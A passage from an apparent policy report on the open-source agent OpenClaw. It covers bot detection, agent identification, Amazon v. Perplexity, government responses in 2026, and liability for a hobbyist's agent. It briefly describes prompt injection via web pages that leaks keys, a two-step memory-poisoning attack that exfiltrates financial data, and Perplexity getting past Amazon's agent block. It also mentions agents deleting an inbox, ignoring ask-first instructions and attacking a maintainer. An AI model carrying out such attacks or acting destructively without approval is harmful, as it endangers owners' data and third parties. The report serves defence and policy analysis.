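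Tests for automation try to distinguish people from programs. Some present a puzzle, known as a CAPTCHA, while others check mouse movements or technical details of the browser. Passing suggests that the visitor is a person but doesn't prove it, and it has become weaker evidence as models have learned to read images and operate a browser. These tests also can't show whether a person stays in control afterwards.

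A test meant to block agents can also block many people on a busy site. Suppose that 1% of a million visits come from agents, and that a test catches 90% of those visits but wrongly flags 1% of visits from people. It would block 9,000 visits from agents and 9,900 from people, so most of the blocked visits would be human. Some would come from disabled people who use software to operate the browser for them.

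A website can ask agents to identify themselves. Browsers already send a line of text with their name, called a user-agent string, but the website can't verify it. A digital signature is harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025.

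The signature proves that the request came from someone who holds the secret key, but not that the agent is safe or that its owner approved the action. An unsigned request may come from a person or an agent. Signatures also suit a company's service better than an open-source program. OpenAI can keep its key on its own servers, but a key included in OpenClaw's public code would be available to everyone. Each OpenClaw owner would need a separate key, which would show that two requests came from the same source but not who that source is.

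Proposed agent IDs are meant to help people find out who is running an agent. In 2024, Alan Chan and other researchers suggested giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, such as its record of past incidents. Another group proposed in 2025 that a user sign a digital statement naming the agent and its permitted tasks, which a website could check before accepting the agent. With such a system, Shambaugh might have been able to complain to the operator, or to a body that knew the operator's name, on the day the post appeared.

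An ID of this kind would prove that a registered person had accepted responsibility for the agent, but not that the person was supervising it or had intended a particular action. An intruder who took over the agent would appear under the owner's name. Someone would also have to check people's identities and keep the records, which would create a new store of personal data. The people most likely to run a harmful agent have the least reason to register, so the system would work only if websites gave unregistered visitors less access, which would affect anyone who prefers to browse anonymously.

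### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has tried several of these barriers against Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The browser on the user's own computer carries out those instructions and exchanges data with Amazon.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves as agents. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop in August, then introduced a technical block. By Amazon's account, Perplexity took less than 24 hours to release a version that got past the block. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that LinkedIn had used unsuccessfully against hiQ.

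On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser's agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while Amazon's case against the company continued. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An appeals court suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect.

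On 4 August, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled the order. Ropes & Gray explain that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and that the court read that word to mean a person and treated the assistant as a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the court concluded that the user was the one who accessed the site. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make it a crime to use a browser with an AI assistant.

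The judges limited the decision to these facts, writing that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". A company might lose if its own servers contact a website, or if its agent acts with less direction from its user. The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service.

The court's reasoning seems to favour OpenClaw's developers at least as much as Perplexity, because an OpenClaw agent usually contacts websites from its owner's machine and the developers have no server in between. But the court described a user with a navigational aid. An agent that shops overnight on a general instruction fits that description less well, so its owner can't assume that the ruling covers everything it does.

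Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the unintended consequences of AI agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place, but the lawsuit continued because it had returned to the lower court. On 21 September, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports this filing and a second dispute that had begun the evening before.

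The second dispute is with Meta. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and Meta declined. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, and Muse users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. Amazon didn't need a court's permission to do this. The August ruling limits its ability to punish an agent's developer under the hacking law, but does not require it to let the agent in.

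Muse is also easier for Amazon to keep out than OpenClaw. It is one product from one company, so Amazon can study how it behaves and ask Meta to change it. People who run OpenClaw use different models, browsers and settings, so Amazon would have to recognise their agents one by one.

### When the gatekeeper is also a competitor

Amazon gave security reasons for blocking Muse, objecting that the assistant does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. A shop has good reason to ask about these things, since a stolen login can cost its customers money.

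But Amazon has its own shopping agents. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) mentions Rufus, which helps customers choose products, and Buy For Me, which buys from other companies' websites. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wanted to promote these tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, which some customers may value and others may use an agent to avoid.

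The appeals judges gave weight to this concern. The order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Several groups that don't sell shopping agents had also supported Perplexity, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned in *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study websites. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents news publishers, sided with Amazon.

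The same problem could affect the chat apps through which people control OpenClaw. FitzGerald describes how Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp in favour of its own, until the European Commission and Italy's competition authority intervened with temporary orders. Meta's change was visible because rivals lost access they already had, but a platform that never lets rivals in can have the same effect on competition without attracting attention.

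FitzGerald wants regulators to make dominant platforms give outside agents meaningful access, and wants users to have the right to export their memories, chat histories and files in human-readable form. Export would help someone switch from one company's agent to another, but it wouldn't get the new agent into Amazon or WhatsApp. The right to access therefore matters more for a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, which already keeps its owner's data in readable files.

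A platform could have a duty to give agents access without having to accept every agent. A regulator could let Amazon limit agents' speed, require a signature and exclude agents that have caused harm, as long as Amazon's own agents had to meet the same conditions. The hard part would be checking whether only the platform's own product can satisfy a security rule that looks neutral.

The case for imposing this duty on matplotlib is much weaker. The project has no rival agent to promote, and anyone whose code it refuses can publish a fork. Its maintainers are protecting their unpaid time, which an access rule written for Amazon could easily use up.

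Agent IDs could make the competition problem worse. If large websites accepted only agents signed by a few approved companies, a hobbyist would have to use one of those companies' products, however carefully they ran their own agent. Letting individuals register would avoid this, but the hobbyist would then have to give their name to whoever kept the register.

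## What have governments done, and how quickly?

Governments can control what is installed on their own office computers, much as Amazon can block agents from its own website, but they don't have that control over people's home computers. In the first months after OpenClaw became famous, the Chinese authorities limited what some state employees could install, while everyone else mostly got advice.

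The table counts days from 27 January 2026, by which time the press was reporting widely on OpenClaw.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Who acted | What they did | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6 | Belgium's cybersecurity centre | Told users to install a security fix | Nobody |
| 4 February | 8 | Thailand's computer emergency team | Passed on a warning about malicious skills | Nobody |
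| 5 February | 9 | China's industry ministry | Warned about unsafe settings | Nobody |
| 12 February | 16 | The Dutch data protection authority | Advised against use on systems with sensitive data | Nobody |
| 17 February | 21 | The US standards agency | Launched a programme on agent standards | Nobody |
| 7 March | 39 | Longgang, a district of Shenzhen | Proposed subsidies for OpenClaw projects | Nobody |
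| 10 March | 42 | China's computer emergency team | Issued a risk alert | Nobody |
| 11 March | 43 | Chinese authorities, according to press reports | Warned state offices and banks not to install OpenClaw | Staff of those bodies |
| 31 March | 63 | A Chinese standards committee | Published a draft security guide for comment | Nobody |
| 8 May | 101 | Three national agencies in China | Issued a policy on AI agents | Mainly officials |
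| 14 May | 107 | Singapore's technology and media regulator | Published advice on running OpenClaw safely | Nobody |

Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on OpenClaw* dates the Chinese alert to 12 March, but China Daily had reported it on the evening of 10 March, so the earlier date must be right. The 11 March date for the office limits is when the news came out, and the notices had gone out over the preceding days.

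### Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain

The first official response took less than a week. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026) concerned the January flaw that let an attacker take over an agent through a malicious link. OpenClaw's developers had released a fix four days earlier, and the centre urged users to install it "with the highest priority" after testing. It added that updating does not undo an earlier break-in. The centre knew of no attacks using the flaw and did not advise anyone to stop using OpenClaw. It issued similar warnings about newer flaws in the following months.

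A national centre can publish a warning this quickly because it needs no new powers to do so, and in this case other people had already found and fixed the flaw. Some agencies were slower to issue the same kind of warning. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the Western Australian government's security team, has a reference number dated 9 March. It lists all versions before the 29 January release as vulnerable, so the fix was already more than five weeks old.

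The Dutch data protection authority gave broader advice on 12 February. Aerdts, the state secretary for economic affairs, repeated it in a reply to parliament on 29 April, urging people to be very cautious with experimental agents such as OpenClaw and to keep them off systems that hold private or confidential data (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*).

Updating the agent, as the Belgian warning advises, closes a known flaw, but a fully updated agent is still open to prompt injection. The Dutch advice to keep the agent away from private data limits the damage from both. But a mailbox is full of private data, so anyone who follows the Dutch advice has to give up much of what people install OpenClaw to do.

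In the reply, Aerdts listed existing European laws that might apply to agents, including the AI Act, but announced no new rule for OpenClaw. Aerdts also promised parliament a revised government position on generative AI later in the year. The reply came 76 days after the authority's warning and more than a month after public interest in OpenClaw had peaked.

After the Dutch data protection authority issued its warning, Britain's data protection commissioner described agentic AI as a future concern, according to MLex's *Agentic AI a future problem, says UK data protection commissioner*. That is hard to defend as a description of the risk, because Moltbook had exposed 35,000 email addresses in January. But the regulator may not yet have many cases to handle, since someone whose own agent leaks their own mail is unlikely to complain to it, and there may be no company for it to investigate.

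### China's warnings

China's industry ministry issued its first notice on 5 February, a week before the Dutch authority. The ministry had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks*. It did not ban the software, but VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* reports that it asked organisations to check which of their copies were reachable from the internet and to tighten logins and access controls.

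More warnings followed in March, after the craze had reached the general public. On 10 March, the national computer emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). The team noted that every major Chinese cloud platform now offered one-click installation, and warned that prompt injection through a web page could make the agent reveal keys stored on the user's machine.

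The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which agent providers and security companies had helped write. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the list warned against practices such as installing from unofficial mirror sites, running the agent from an administrator account, adding skills that ask for passwords, and turning off logs.

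The advice was stricter for workplaces. The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*, tells companies to keep unapproved agents off their internal networks and to run approved ones on a separate part of the network. Another notice carried by Huanqiu warns industrial firms against giving OpenClaw system-level permissions. An agent that misread an instruction in a factory could stop a production line or damage equipment.

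On 22 March, the emergency team and an industry association issued recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui (2026), in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). The advice to cloud providers may matter most, because Alibaba Cloud alone hosted 45% of the exposed copies that SecurityScorecard found.

From 31 March to 15 April, a national standards committee held a consultation on a security guide for "openclaw-type intelligent agents". Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents*, records no final version.

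### Limits on office computers

The strictest Chinese measure was never published. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reports that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. The article's sources are unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some headlines called the notices a ban, which is roughly accurate for the staff who received them but not for the whole country.

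Unlike public warnings, these notices can be enforced. A bank can search its computers for OpenClaw, record how many copies it finds, delete them, and discipline an employee who reinstalls it. It can do this without the cooperation of OpenClaw's maintainers or any model company.

In limiting the use of agents inside government, the authorities seem to have objected more to employees installing them without approval than to the agents themselves. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "Government Lobster" that the city's Futian district runs as a digital employee, and quotes a supplier who says departments across the country want similar products.

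### Subsidies for the same software

Meanwhile, local governments were proposing to pay people to use OpenClaw. Longgang published its draft measures on 7 March, three days before the emergency team's alert. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) counts six districts that released similar drafts within a week, offering up to 20 million yuan to a single recipient, and describes them as competing for start-ups.

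The largest sums went to company founders, but much of the money was meant to spread the software itself. According to the Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, the district proposed to:

- support "lobster service zones" where people could have OpenClaw installed free of charge;
- pay up to 40% of what a company spent on buying or building an OpenClaw system, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year;
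- pay 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device sold ready to use;
- give up to 2 million yuan to developers who contributed important code or published skills useful to local industries;
- open public data on transport, health care and city management, with personal details removed.

Hefei's high-tech zone offered vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan for computing power, 2 million for the use of models and 1 million for training text, according to the China Securities Journal (2026). On 11 March, the day the "six dos and six don'ts" appeared, the state-backed National Supercomputing Internet also offered each user 10 million free tokens for OpenClaw, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). An agent that uses 100 million tokens a month would exhaust them in about three days, enough only for a trial.

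The Longgang measures were a draft open to public comment, and the other districts' packages were also drafts. They show what officials wanted in March, but not how much money the districts later paid.

The warnings and the subsidies came from parts of the state with different incentives, because a cybersecurity agency is blamed for break-ins and a district government gets credit for new companies. The two policies can also be compatible, since a city may want start-ups to experiment with OpenClaw but not want it on a bank's computers. Some local officials tried to do both. The China Securities Journal reports that Wuxi's high-tech zone proposed to explore an "AI compliance service centre" alongside its grants.

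A subsidy could be a better safety measure than a warning, because it could protect people who install OpenClaw without reading any advice. A district that pays 40% of a project's cost can require an isolated machine and an up-to-date version before it pays, and its free installation zones could set up every copy that way. This works only for people who want the money, and a district that asked for too much would risk losing start-ups to another district.

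### Does China's May policy bind anyone?

On 8 May, the Cyberspace Administration of China issued "Implementation Opinions" on AI agents jointly with the country's economic planning agency and industry ministry. One passage bars agents from exploiting people through data or human-like behaviour, according to the summary in China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document a set of guidelines, while Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups it with measures on AI ethics and human-like AI as one of three regulatory developments of July 2026.

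Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the full text, which contains no start date and no penalties. Most of its 38 numbered points call for officials to research, support, encourage or explore something. China Policy summarises one passage as a prohibition, but that passage comes under a heading about improving policies, regulations and ethical norms, and describes what those should prevent.

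Point 11, which divides uses of agents by risk, comes closest to a binding rule. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses are allowed and apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". These instructions are for regulators, and a company would have to comply once a regulator had acted under one of those other rules. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies assessing themselves, platforms enforcing their own rules and industry associations setting standards.

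The Opinions direct officials but do not by themselves oblige OpenClaw users to do anything. Wang Xinrui, a Chinese lawyer cited by China Policy, similarly describes them as a supporting document for governments, state-owned firms and large platform companies, with legislation to follow. They still matter, because a Chinese bank or hospital would be unwise to ignore what three national agencies want.

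The policy also aims to increase the use of agents. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official presents it as a step towards a target, set in August 2025, of more than 70% adoption of smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The document lists 19 areas for agents, from farming to the courts, and supports open-source agent frameworks. It also proposes exploring a platform that would hold agents' digital identities and information about their developers. If websites came to require registration there, the platform could reach self-hosted agents, but the policy does not say that these agents must register.

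Such a policy depends heavily on there being a supplier. A regulator can order a company to recall a medical agent it has sold to hospitals, but nobody could order a recall of OpenClaw. The Chinese authorities have acted forcefully when there was a company to deal with. According to China Policy, about two weeks before the policy appeared, they blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, an AI agent company, and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

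### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a framework for AI agents in January 2026, before most people had heard of OpenClaw. The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, its advice includes introducing agents gradually, monitoring them afterwards, and telling users what an agent can do and what the users themselves are responsible for.

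IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applied the framework to OpenClaw on 14 May. It came more than three months after the Belgian warning but is far more useful to someone who has decided to run the program. IMDA drew on the experience of government technologists and of companies that had tried OpenClaw, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

Some of the advice addresses failures that had already happened, such as the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox. IMDA explains that a model may forget or bypass an instruction to ask before acting, so it recommends enforcing approval outside the model, for example by withholding a permission until a person grants it. It then advises owners to test this by asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval.

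IMDA also describes a two-step attack. An attacker first gets an instruction into the agent's long-term memory, such as to gather all financial data in one place when preparing a report. A later message adds an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. Neither instruction looks dangerous alone, but the next time the owner asks for a financial report, the agent sends the data to the attacker. Restarting the agent does not help, because the instructions are still in its memory.

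For this reason, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), published two weeks later, recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a copy known to be clean. The agency also condensed IMDA's advice into separate lists for individuals and organisations. The list for individuals has six points and is short enough that a hobbyist might read it. IMDA's full version includes measures that few hobbyists will set up, such as a proxy that controls all outgoing traffic.

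The United States has concentrated on technical standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* commits the agency to supporting industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The announcement imposes no rules and does not mention OpenClaw.

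Despite its date, the initiative was probably not a quick response to OpenClaw. The same centre had already asked for information on securing agents in January, when few people outside programming circles knew of the project, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported on the 15th. Standards take a long time to write, and they help owners of existing copies only if the maintainers adopt them and the owners then update. They may be most useful to websites, which need an agreed way to recognise agents before they can set conditions for them.

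### Employers' bans

Some private employers restricted OpenClaw before any government is known to have restricted it on its own machines. By 8 February, day 12, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had told employees not to use it at work, according to Financial News (2026). Kakao said it was protecting its "information assets" and that the restriction covered its internal network and work devices. Asia Business Daily also reported the three bans.

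Like a Chinese state bank, an employer owns the machines, runs the network and can dismiss people who break its rules, and it can set those rules in an afternoon. But it has no control outside its own network. An engineer at Kakao could still run OpenClaw at home, and if that agent had access to a work account, the company might have trouble noticing.

Companies that ban OpenClaw may still use other agents. Naver barred its employees from using OpenClaw, but by June it had provided Claude Code to its entire engineering organisation, according to Anthropic, which sells the product. Claude Code can also run commands and change files, but it comes from a supplier, so Naver could sign a contract, set conditions for all its engineers at once, and complain to Anthropic if the product failed.

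### Did any warning change what people did?

There is little sign that the early warnings slowed adoption. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* reports, without giving figures, that use kept growing despite them. The crowd outside Tencent's headquarters gathered on 6 March, 29 days after the Chinese industry ministry's first notice. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, told Bloomberg that adoption was "still outpacing" regulators who usually respond very quickly.

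A week after the Belgian warning, most of the control panels that SecurityScorecard sorted by name in its worldwide scan still seemed to lack the January fixes. A Belgian notice probably reached few people in other countries, so this result does not show that the warning failed in Belgium.

Interest in OpenClaw fell after the Chinese warnings of March, but the software's difficulty and rising cost drove people away in the same weeks, so it is unclear how much the warnings contributed, if at all.

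A better test would compare how quickly owners in Belgium and in neighbouring countries updated OpenClaw in the week after 2 February, much as economists did with French music sales to judge the HADOPI law. Companies that scan the internet could do this, since they can usually tell which country a server is in and often which version of OpenClaw it runs. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The French result might not apply to OpenClaw, because people in France had reason to fear losing their internet connection, while someone who ignored the advice about OpenClaw risked no penalty.

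The effect of the office bans should be easier to measure, because the organisations can inspect their own machines. The Chinese notices required some organisations to report what they found. The authorities have not released any counts, so it is not known how many copies state employees had installed, or how many employees moved their agent to a computer at home.

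## Who is legally responsible for a hobbyist's agent?

Hobbyists who ignore official advice about OpenClaw face no penalty for that alone, but they may have to pay damages if their agent harms someone. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so a hypothetical accident is the easiest way to see how the law might apply.

Suppose a hobbyist runs OpenClaw on a rented server with a paid model and a free skill written by a stranger. A neighbour has shared an online folder with the hobbyist, who tells the agent to tidy it. The skill contains careless instructions to delete anything that looks like a duplicate and to put a backup on a public web page. The agent deletes the neighbour's only copies of some family photographs and publishes a letter from the neighbour's doctor.

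The hobbyist, the framework's authors, the skill's author, the model company and the host all contributed to the harm. Some laws would let the neighbour claim compensation from one or more of them. Others only let an authority order changes or impose fines, which would not compensate the neighbour.

### The user

The neighbour would probably first bring a claim against the hobbyist, most obviously for negligence, which means causing harm through carelessness. In the United States, the neighbour would have to show that the hobbyist owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. European countries have similar rules under various names.

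In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

If the agent had a 1 in 500 chance of destroying files worth $5,000, the expected loss was $10. Copying the folder first would have cost almost nothing, so skipping that step was careless. Setting up an isolated machine would have taken a weekend, which is worth far more than $10, so under the formula it would not be required for this risk alone.

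The last part of the claim could be the hardest to establish. American courts have not settled whether deleted files count as damaged property, and they seldom compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases.

Agency law would be of limited help to the neighbour, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. A legal agent is a person who acts for someone else and under their control. An employer, for example, must usually pay for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. If a similar rule applied to the hobbyist's software, the neighbour would not have to prove that the hobbyist was careless.

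Treating the program as an instrument also prevents the hobbyist from blaming it as if it were a disobedient employee. Since January 2026, California has explicitly barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

The European Union's AI Act places few duties on private users. It distinguishes a provider, who supplies an AI system, from a deployer, who uses one under their own authority. The definition of a deployer in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone using a system for "a personal non-professional activity". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat an activity as professional if it regularly earns the person money. A freelancer who uses an agent to answer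 clients' emails is therefore a deployer, while the hobbyist who uses the same agent to tidy a folder is not. The freelancer is still a deployer if the agent chooses each step, because a deployer only has to decide what to use the system for and how.

EU data protection law (the GDPR) also has an exemption for personal and household activities, but it is narrower. In 2003, the EU's highest court considered the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about colleagues on a web page, including one colleague's foot injury. The court held that publishing personal data to an unlimited number of people on the internet is not a household activity.

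The doctor's letter is health data too, so the neighbour may have a claim under the GDPR. The neighbour could seek compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and would have to prove actual damage, though it need not be serious. The hobbyist could reply that Lindqvist chose to publish, whereas the agent published without being asked. It is unclear whether a court would accept that distinction.

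The two exemptions can lead to opposite results. The Commission's guidelines count deepfakes that a private person posts on social media as personal use, which is exempt from the deployer's duties in the AI Act. Under the Lindqvist ruling, the same post may well break data protection law. A European who put a stranger's photos on a public dating profile, as happened to June Chong in Malaysia, would therefore face more legal risk under data protection law than under the AI Act.

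### The framework's authors and the AI Act

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for prohibited systems, high-risk systems, and systems with transparency duties under Article 50. The law firm Orrick calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" in *The EU AI Act* (2024) because of these exceptions.

Article 50 matters most for OpenClaw. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI. According to the Commission's guidelines, an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, and a provider that cannot predict when its agent will meet people should design it to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to do so. Such disclosure would have made it much easier for Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, to find out who was running the agent that attacked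 him. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

OpenClaw's foundation could argue that these duties do not apply to it because OpenClaw is only a component. The guidelines exempt free and open-source tools that are not AI systems in themselves. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce an output, and OpenClaw comes without a model, so it cannot do that until the user connects one. But people install OpenClaw specifically to run an agent, and the guidelines list agents among the systems that Article 50 covers. The argument would not work for a package that includes a model, such as NVIDIA's NemoClaw.

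The foundation could also argue that it does not make OpenClaw available on the market, because the Act's definition covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". It could not rely on OpenClaw being free, since the definition includes products supplied free of charge. The foundation is a non-profit, but it has corporate sponsors and paid staff. Kazeeva, a researcher at the Software Competence Center Hagenberg in Austria, criticises the Act for not defining exempt open-source systems precisely, and this makes it harder to tell whether OpenClaw is exempt.

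High-risk systems have much heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight. They include systems intended for uses such as deciding access to education, so whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines from May would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. For example, a foundation that advertised skills for screening job applicants could hardly claim to have excluded recruitment.

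The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the open-source and personal-use exemptions. It also banned systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent if the provider intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. The ban has applied since 2 December and covers open-source systems.

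The ban also requires providers to correct misuse that others report to them. The recitals (explanatory introduction) to the published law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), state that corrections should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and they mention open-source releases. An open-source developer might therefore comply by publishing a safer version, without having to recall copies that nobody can find.

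Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers designed the Act for systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and separate roles for the people involved. An agent fits that design poorly. The model company knows most about the model's weaknesses, while the deployer knows which accounts and tools the agent can use. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many hands" problem and doubt that requiring providers to share information will solve it.

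They concentrate on high-risk agents that use the most capable models. A hobbyist's agent is in some ways harder to regulate, because the user is not a deployer, the framework's authors may be exempt, and the skill's author may never have had contact with either.

### Security flaws and defective products

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the AI Act is one of several laws that apply to companies supplying agents. Two of the others, the Cyber Resilience Act and the new Product Liability Directive, treat open-source developers differently from companies that sell products.

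The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

The law places lighter duties on an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. OpenClaw's foundation probably qualifies, since companies such as Microsoft build on its code. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software it helps to develop, but authorities cannot fine it for failing to do so. Volunteers who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties.

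The foundation that maintains OpenClaw's code may not have to report exploited flaws until December 2027. The reporting article applies only to manufacturers, and a separate article that extends it to stewards takes effect then. On a literal reading, a company that sells a device with OpenClaw inside must already report such flaws.

The Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers compensation for damage caused by defective products. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

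The directive covers software and counts the destruction of data as damage unless the data were used for professional purposes. The neighbour's family photographs would therefore qualify, but a wedding photographer's client files would not. Family photographs may have no market value, and each country decides whether to compensate for sentimental loss. Publishing the doctor's letter would support a claim only if it caused a medically recognised psychological injury.

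But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the resulting defects. This protects unpaid developers while giving the victim someone to claim from. In the example, a hobbyist put the parts together at home, so no company takes on that liability. The neighbour could still sue the hobbyist for carelessness, but could not use the directive's easier rules.

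The directive also covers only products placed on the market after 9 December. Copies of OpenClaw from the spring craze come under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive applies to software.

| Date | Law | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Agents must disclose that they are AI |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws |
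| 2 December 2026 | AI Act | Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Deadline for national laws |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk uses, postponed from August 2026 |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Remaining duties, including those of stewards |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Duties for AI in regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

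In the United States, the neighbour would have to persuade a court that the framework's developers owed a duty of care to strangers. OpenClaw's MIT licence disclaims all liability, but the neighbour never accepted that licence. The developers could argue that the user chose to turn on broad access and install the skill. The neighbour's best reply would be that OpenClaw runs commands without asking by default, and that its developers had plenty of warning of what could go wrong.

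### Tornado Cash and code without an owner

American courts have considered how far developers are legally responsible for code they cannot switch off. The dispute was about money laundering and involved Tornado Cash, which mixes people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. Tornado Cash uses smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, and in 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the main ones. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it.

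In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* explains that the court did not consider immutable smart contracts to be "property" that the Treasury could sanction. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

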